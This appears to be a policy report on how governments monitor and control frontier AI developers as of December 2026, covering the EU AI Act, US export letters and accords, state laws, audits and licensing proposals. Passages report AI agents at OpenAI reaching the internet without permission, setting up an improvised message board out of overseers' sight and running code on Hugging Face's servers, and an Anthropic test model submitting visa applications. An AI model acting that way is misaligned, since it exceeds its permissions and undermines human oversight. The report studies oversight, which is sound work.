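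Governments could start by collecting basic information about AI products, such as how many people use them, how much each industry and region uses them, what people use them for, and whether they let a model operate tools such as a web browser. If companies volunteered this information, the most cooperative ones would be overrepresented. Governments could also compel answers, as Britain's statistics office can when it surveys businesses. This scheme is a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from other industries, where results are mixed. For example, investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

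### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and their colleagues. A government that could read these conversations would be running a surveillance programme. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate conversations, or analysing them with methods that protect privacy. For example, a company could count conversations about medication on its own computers and send officials only the total. Very small totals can still identify a person or organisation, such as the only clinic in a town that uses a particular product, so the company would have to merge or omit them.

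Totals work well for questions about jobs or hiring, but they don't reveal rare and dangerous behaviour. A count of 40,000 conversations about chemistry won't identify the one person planning an attack. To find that person, someone has to examine individual conversations, and the developer or host is better placed to do this than a government. Officials can ask that company how often it finds such cases and what it does about them. They have no one to ask about a published model running on a private computer, because no company receives the data.

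Companies have their own reasons for secrecy, since figures on use by industry and region would show competitors where customers are and where nobody is selling yet. Stein and colleagues note that publishing some of this might be good for competition. They also warn that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety where governments promised companies complete confidentiality. Criminals could also learn what works from detailed incident reports. A reasonable compromise is to give officials the details and publish totals after a delay, with an exception for anything that potential victims need to know immediately.

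### What insiders add

A reporting form only covers questions that somebody thought of in advance, but an employee can tell officials about a model that isn't on the list, a warning that managers dismissed, or a safety test shortened to meet a deadline. After the June 27 alert at OpenAI, for example, if a responder had disagreed with the advice to let the test continue, they could have called a regulator two weeks before the worst of the attack on Hugging Face.

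Employees also know whether their colleagues believe what the company says in public, which test scores would not show. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). The researcher said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Mills's account of employees who doubt that their own models are safe to release is the same kind of information.

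Tips from insiders can be unreliable. An employee may see only one project, misunderstand it or have a grudge, and other people can't easily question a journalist's anonymous source. Officials can best use tips to decide which logs and emails to request. To send them, employees need a confidential way to contact officials and protection against retaliation. Barnett and colleagues list protected whistleblower channels among the measures that face no technological obstacle, so the remaining obstacles are legal and political.

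Whistleblowers can expose problems that a company knows about and doesn't report, but they can't report what no insider has noticed. The January incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's files for about seven months, and outsiders found the German wiki. Regular searches of a company's records are therefore needed to find what its staff have missed.

| Object | Available signal | Who holds it | Main blind spot |
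|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of internal models | Results of regular tests | Developer | Prototypes that few staff use |
| Use of AI in AI research | Agents' tasks and permissions | Developer | Gains in speed that nobody measures |
| Security | Alerts, access records and attempts to break the isolation | Developer and its security contractors | Warnings that staff consider harmless |
| Computing stock | Number of chips, divided between internal and customer use | Developer and cloud companies | What the chips are computing |
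| Incidents during tests | Transcripts and network records | Developer, testing partner and sometimes the victim | Cases that nobody looks for |
| Integration into products | Amount of use by industry and region | Company hosting the model | Published models on private computers |
| Everyday use | Purpose of requests and tools used | Product's developer and the host | Rare misuse hidden in totals |
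| Effects on people | Complaints, surveys and employment figures | People affected, regulators and statistics offices | People who don't know that AI was involved |
| Concerns inside the company | Accounts from staff | Current and former employees | Problems that no employee has noticed |

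## Monitoring powers and promises now in force

How much developers tell officials depends on what happens if they refuse. An official with a legal power can demand a document or access to a model, and a company that refuses faces a penalty. A company with a legal duty to report must send the information the law lists without being asked, but nothing more. A voluntary promise covers whatever the company agreed to, and breaking it risks only the company's reputation and its good relations with the government.

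The improvised message board that OpenAI agents set up in May 2026 shows how powers, reporting duties and promises differ. An official with the power to demand the network records could have used it only after learning that there was something to ask about. A reporting duty would have required OpenAI to report the event if it met the legal definition of an incident. Under a promise, OpenAI would have decided for itself whether to mention it.

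The European Union has powers over developers, while US states mostly impose duties on them. The US federal government relies on promises, although in June 2026 it also used export law to take two models off the market.

### The AI Act's ladder

The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 55 also requires the company to test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

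On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through the AI Office. The Act sets out a ladder of measures:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code.
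3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

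The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after it got these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have checked which rules applied to them and prepared their documents. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

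The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Officials could use tips from these channels to decide what to demand under Article 91.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, fills in details that the Act leaves open. For example, it gives signatories five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Companies that sign promise to follow the code, which gives them a recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

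In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is especially useful because the answers could reveal a loss of oversight before it contributes to another incident.

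The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, so in these cases it had used little more than the first of its enforcement powers. In an open letter to EU leaders organised by three civil society groups, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the Commission to be ready to use the others, including fines and removal from the market. They also complained, as Uuk reports, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

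Periodic reports are a particularly poor way to monitor AI agents. A report describes a model at one time, but what an agent does also depends on its tools, its permissions and the other agents it interacts with, all of which can change within days. OpenAI's agents went from reaching the internet without permission to running code on Hugging Face's servers in about seven weeks. The whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly reports. Article 92 lets officials look more closely, but it only helps if they know when to use it.

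### What CAISI may test

CAISI has no comparable power over American developers. It relies on voluntary testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so that it can look for dangerous abilities that the safeguards might hide.

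CAISI has better access than an ordinary customer gets, and a badly written law might have secured less. But CAISI can't require that access. Its tests also concentrate on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

President Trump's main order on testing before release, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Several agencies must develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The commerce secretary, through the head of NIST, only has to be among those the agencies consult, and the order doesn't mention CAISI by name.

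The order gives the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". That sharing may happen well before public release. The government and the developer can also choose the partners together, so that hospitals or banks, for example, can use the model to find flaws in their own systems first.

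The threshold depends on hacking ability alone. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't be covered, although CAISI could still test it by agreement.

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. Under the order alone, a developer could therefore decline to take part and still release its model. But the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

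### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, two models Anthropic had launched days earlier. This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone.

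The government had heard that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

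The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the concern about military intelligence. But the letter covered every foreigner, while the regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia.

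The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, and doesn't publish them. Commerce had never used one this broadly. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to block the directive, but the situation changed before the lawsuit was resolved.

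On June 26, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer model, stayed unavailable. Lutnick later withdrew the controls on both models after his department reassessed the risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic had reportedly agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. These commitments are formally promises, but Anthropic made them while the government was blocking its best products.

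### Does a release now need the government's consent?

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the White House what the model could do, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Lutnick called Sam Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default.

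On July 8, the administration gave its "green light" for a general release, and the launch followed the next day. Google also gave the government early access to the model 3.5 Flash Cyber that month, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore needed the government's consent in practice in June and early July. Anthropic had no lawful way to keep serving foreign users without a licence. OpenAI was under no published order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Google's case is weaker evidence, because early access doesn't show that the government could or would have stopped the release.

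In August the administration finished the framework that the June order had called for, but decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it reportedly doesn't define either condition clearly. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies.

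During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company's staff may have only limited access. This seems to be the only part of the framework that affects internal deployment. However, it would begin when the company hands over a model that is almost ready to launch, and by then staff may have used earlier versions for months.

The framework appears to exclude models with published weights. That spares smaller American developers a review, though some of them fear that customers will prefer models the government has approved. It also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, as Nolan points out, though a voluntary American review could do little about those.

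The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for key documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the White House later refused to hand them over, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the review has become a formality or whether officials have delayed other models since the summer.

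No general law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. But a leading developer that released a closed model with strong hacking skills against the government's wishes would have good reason to expect a letter like the one Anthropic received. The threat is strongest for companies with many foreign customers and employees, which includes every large developer. It would be harder to use against a model whose weights are already public.

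### The accord and the SI Force

The White House accord of September 29 is a two-page set of promises, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
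- An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Each of the accord's four layers sends findings upwards within the company, but none requires them to go to a public official. The accord could still make a developer much better informed about its own models, which has some value, since OpenAI's leaders took weeks to grasp what their agents were doing. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, presented the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law one day.

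The SI Force is supposed to connect these promises to the government. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, and has 120 days to do its work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from that meeting, so they would end on February 12, 2027. If they are counted from the launch on October 4, they would end on February 1.

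Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and helps run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. According to a White House account, participants in the meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules.

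The force's leaders have nevertheless warned companies that they won't tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. An early-warning system could fill the biggest gap in the accord by sending information to officials. But a company that reports late wouldn't break any of the force's own rules, so officials could punish it only through some other power, such as export controls or government contracts. A developer can't know in advance which power they would use or how severe the punishment would be.

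On December 3 the administration announced dates for the accord's promises, which Stan lists:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
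| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, but these dates are easy to meet. A company can meet the December 31 deadline by hiring an auditor who hasn't yet examined anything, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, and the board meeting is only a goal.

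### Cooperation or binding rules?

The administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American developers and weaken the country's lead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also cites the cost of complying with different state laws. The June order presents cooperation as the way to get secure models into use quickly. Cooperation also lets officials change a test as soon as advances in models make it outdated, and the six companies agreed on the accord faster than Congress usually passes a law.

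Third Way, a centrist think tank, replies that a company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes, which is the obvious weakness of CAISI's agreements. Third Way wants mandatory vetting before release, with the power to block a model that fails.

Other critics worry more about the government than about the companies. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, objects that appointees decide "company by company" who gets a new model, without a law or any oversight. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a rival of a company in which the president's family had invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes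 regulation, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing and expects it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's rules.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes have to stop a model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to stop models quickly, with public disclosure and court review.

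The events of June greatly weakened the case for cooperation. Cooperation appeals to developers mainly because they avoid a licence, but Anthropic and OpenAI had to wait for permission anyway, without published criteria or a clear way to appeal. A statute would bind officials as well as companies, but it would have to leave testers free to change their methods to keep the flexibility that makes the present agreements useful.

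### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is close to what Arnold and Llerena want, although the law lets the company decide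 how to assess the risk.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own published framework.

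That last provision makes some promises legally binding. If a company writes that it will test every model for hacking ability before internal use and then skips a test, the state can sue it. A company can protect itself by promising less, so the law works best when customers or rivals make a vague framework embarrassing.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much of California's law but takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

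| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main target | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
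| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither state can demand to test a model or block its release. The penalties are also small for large developers. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. A lawsuit could still worry the company more than the fine, because it would bring bad publicity and might force the company to disclose internal documents.

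The threshold may cause problems sooner than the penalties do. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. A company that has crossed the threshold once remains a frontier developer, but it may not have to publish a release report for a new model that falls below the threshold, however capable that model is.

### Britain and China

AISI has some of the most experienced testers in any government, but it depends on developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would reportedly not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. British regulators have legal powers in their own fields, such as the use of personal data, but these don't entitle AISI to access a frontier model. AISI can still test a model after release, as any customer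 can, but its warning may then come too late.

China relies much more on powers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice it must do both before launch, so the system is close to licensing. Officials can inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Much of this checking concerns political and other forbidden content, so it may reveal little about whether a model can hack a water utility. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, including those it deploys only internally.

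The table shows what each authority can do about a frontier model as of December 2026.

| Authority | Can demand | Can test | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office and European Commission | Documents, information and incident reports | Yes, with compulsory access under Article 92 | Yes, by requiring restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| CAISI | Nothing from American developers | Models that developers submit, and published models | No |
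| NSA and partner agencies | Nothing under the June order | Covered models that developers submit, for up to 30 days | Not under the June order |
| US Commerce Department | Information in licence applications | Through CAISI | In effect, through export licences, on a disputed legal basis |
| SI Force | Nothing, but it expects early warnings | No; the companies hire auditors | No |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | No | No, but it can seek penalties |
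| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Incident reports and safety disclosures | No | No, but it can seek penalties |
| AISI | Nothing | Models that developers submit, and models already on sale | No |
| Chinese authorities | Filings and explanations of data and algorithms | Public services, through assessments and inspections | Yes, for services to the public in China |

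## Proposed forms of oversight: disclosure, audit, supervision and licensing

Suppose a developer's engineers have been using a new model to write code for three weeks when an internal test shows that it can take over a water utility's control system without human help. The company never meant to sell the model, but it wants to keep using it because the engineers now get far more done.

Under current American law, officials may learn of the finding late or never. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of risks from internal use, usually every three months, and the finding might appear there. It isn't a critical safety incident, because the model hasn't hurt anyone, escaped or deceived its developer. CAISI will know only if the company chooses to tell it. Proposals to change this range from a simple register of models to a licence, and differ in who would learn about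 the test and who could make the engineers stop.

### Registration and disclosure

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, proposed a national registry of large models. Developers would confidentially tell a government office how they had built each model and what it could do.

Registration is a small burden for companies, and it would let officials know which models exist, which they can't determine today. How seriously companies take a registry depends on what happens to unregistered models. If cloud companies and business customers may deal only with registered models, a developer that skips registration gives up most of its market. But losing customers is no deterrent when the company will never sell the model. To cover the water utility case, the law would have to require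 registration at the start of training or of internal use, and fine companies that don't comply.

A register also goes out of date. If the company registered its model in January and the hacking ability turned up in June, the entry would be five months old and wrong about the most important fact. Under Helen Toner's proposal for quarterly tests of the best internal model, officials would get the result within thirteen weeks, and after six or seven on average if such abilities are equally likely to turn up at any point in the quarter.

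Her CSET colleagues Dixon and Frase have also worked on reporting between those dates. Their paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) examines how other industries report accidents and recommends combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones and with complaints from the public. An engineer worried about the water test could then write to the authority that evening, even if the test didn't meet any legal definition of an incident.

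The main complaint about disclosure is that nobody has to act on the information. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that the government should set binding federal standards, without which transparency will keep falling short. In the water case they are only partly right, because an official who learns about the test can warn the utilities to repair their systems, even with no power over the model. Those repairs may be more urgent than any action at the company. But if the company's own security is poor and its agents have internet access, a warning isn't enough, and a registrar can only ask the company to be careful.

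### Auditors and embedded assessors

A registrar also has to rely on the company's account of what the test showed, whereas an auditor can check the records. Audits vary widely in how much assurance they add, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, roughly what outside testers already do for developers. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor, so governments that don't trust each other could rely on it to verify a treaty.

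An AAL-1 auditor might spend two weeks on a company's public model in February, find nothing wrong, and never learn that the company also has an internal model. An AAL-4 auditor would need enough independent information, such as what the company's chips were doing, to notice a model the company had not disclosed. No auditor works at that level today. When a company announces that it has passed an audit, officials can use the scale to ask which level the audit reached. Six companies promised the White House that they would have external auditors by the end of 2026, but those audits could be at any level.

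The closest thing to a current deep audit is a set of voluntary arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six people from METR now have access much like an employee's, and compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

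METR's access at Anthropic looks better suited to finding something unexpected. Assessors who move around a company like employees may hear about an internal model that nobody thought to put in a contract, while an assessor with an agreed scope might have to negotiate before looking at it. Redaction terms also matter. A company could sensibly remove the method of attack from a report on the water test, but if it also removed the words "water utility", readers would learn only that a model had a worrying ability, and utilities would not know to repair anything. Even a short delay would leave them less time for repairs.

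Embedded assessors can warn people but can't make the engineers stop, and they have access because the companies allow it. A law could make access compulsory, as the September letter asked, but that wouldn't settle which standard the auditor applies. An audit against the company's own rules will find nothing wrong if those rules allow engineers to keep using a dangerous model.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

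On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that an American-led standards body do the testing. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the United States and is funded by them. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

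Frontier developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process was shown to work, it would become mandatory for companies deploying a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

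The most careful assessment of the idea is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both have worked in agencies that such a regulator would affect. They think the form is reasonable but identify five questions it leaves open.

A standards body funded by developers would have a conflict of interest similar to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, guards against this by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board, though the public members' interests can drift towards the industry's over time. FINRA also has roughly 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and lose little income. If five frontier developers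 shared a standards body's costs equally, a dispute that drove out two of them would cut its income by 40%.

Secrecy is an even harder problem, because these tests would produce national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations don't. If the intelligence agencies take control of everything sensitive, the body becomes a branch of them without their usual protections. If they stay out, the body may fail to examine abilities that a foreign government discovers first. Nguyen and colleagues also ask why allies would trust an industry-funded American body, or why the public would trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.

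The proposals still leave questions about access and measurement. Companies now grant access to their models one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and most people who can test these models properly work for the companies. Certificates also go out of date as companies update their models.

To protect independence, Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts. Money from outside the industry, which still has to be found, would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". The industry would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. For example, RAND, which does classified research, could work with a civil liberties group like the Center for Democracy & Technology. This is better than relying on the board, since a developer that stopped paying would reduce funding for the equipment but couldn't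 change the standards.

They would also tie multiyear funding to access, including access to models that the company hasn't deployed. In the water utility case, the body would never see the model under Hassabis's plan alone, because companies submit models before release and this company doesn't plan to release it. With the access clause, the body's testers could find the ability themselves. Refusing a certificate would still have no effect, because the model isn't going on the market.

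Another proposal is to release findings in tiers: everyone would see a rating, the developer would receive detailed findings, and details of the most dangerous abilities would be classified. Classification would help keep methods of attack secret, but the engineers at a water utility, who need to know which equipment to fix, generally have no security clearance. The oversight body would need a way to write warnings specific enough for them to use.

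### Supervisors who stay

Peter Wills, a legal scholar, has argued for regulatory supervision of frontier developers. Supervisors would have a right to information and the discretion to decide what a company must fix. They could also work in teams that each stay with one developer and get to know it well.

A member of such a team might hear about the water test the same afternoon. She could ask how many engineers use the model, whether its agents can reach the internet, and who can copy the weights. If the answers were good, she might let the work continue in an isolated network while the company tightened its security. If they were bad, and the law gave her the power, she could tell the company to switch the model off until its security was tighter. It would be hard to write a rule in advance that got both cases right.

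Familiarity helps with smaller signs too. A supervisor might also have let OpenAI's hacking test continue after the alert on June 27. But one who had read about the agents' message board in May, and had no test to finish, would have had more reason to ask what was going on.

Banks and nuclear plants have had this kind of oversight for decades. Examiners work on the largest American banks all year, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. It has traditionally moved them after seven years at most, because inspectors who stay too long may start to see things as the plant's operators do.

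Bank supervision also shows the risk of letting supervisors decide when to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems but had been too slow to make the bank fix them. A supervisor of AI companies could fall behind in the same way, and much faster. A partial remedy is to require the supervisor, once a model passes a certain level of danger, to impose a restriction within days or explain in writing why not.

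*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a common scale of hazard levels within six months. Each level would have its own safeguards, and independent examiners inside the companies would check them. The framework draws on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, the biosafety levels for laboratories, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories.

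A hazard scale would make supervision more predictable, and companies would know what to prepare for. The hardest part is assigning models to levels, because the same model could be placed at different levels depending on the test setup, whereas a laboratory can classify a virus once. Examiners would therefore have to agree on a test setup as well as a scale, and keep revising both.

Koonin objected to the bank comparison on the grounds that an AI company, unlike a bank, can leave. But frontier developers depend on the United States for customers, staff and data centres. The export letter of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models within days. A supervisor that controlled access to the American market would have strong leverage over any company that wanted to sell there, but much less over one willing to publish its weights and give up the revenue.

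### Licences and deadlines

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that AI models should be approved before release, comparing them to cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the United States vets before they reach the public. Third Way thinks either CAISI or private verifiers could do the vetting, as long as it is mandatory and repeated as models change.

OpenAI has proposed a similar-looking rule, a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under this plan CAISI couldn't block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI had too few testers to finish on time, models could be released before their evaluations were complete.

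American drug law once had this flaw. In 1960 a new drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed thalidomide, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug must wait for the agency's approval, however long that takes. The change also delays useful drugs, and a slow AI licensing office would likewise delay models that could help hospitals or utilities find their own flaws.

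The more basic difficulty is that finding nothing dangerous in 30 days doesn't prove a model safe, so a licence may give customers more confidence than the evidence supports. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model. This is more realistic, but the licence then depends on whether the company keeps following its procedures, so the licensing office also needs supervisors.

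A licence for release also does nothing about the water utility model, and it could make such cases more common. If approval takes months and internal use needs none, a developer has a good reason to keep its strongest models for its own engineers, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already discussing in November.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals combine these designs in different ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. None is law. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

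| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can block a model | By intervening against a dangerous model | By refusing approval before release | By order of the commerce secretary |
| Internal deployment | In the July version, risk reports and emergency orders cover it | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal deployment |
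| Pace of capability | No direct limit | No direct limit | CAISI may require limits |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains how that version would work. Trahan revised the bill in November, so some details may have changed. The July version would put developers in three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

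| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
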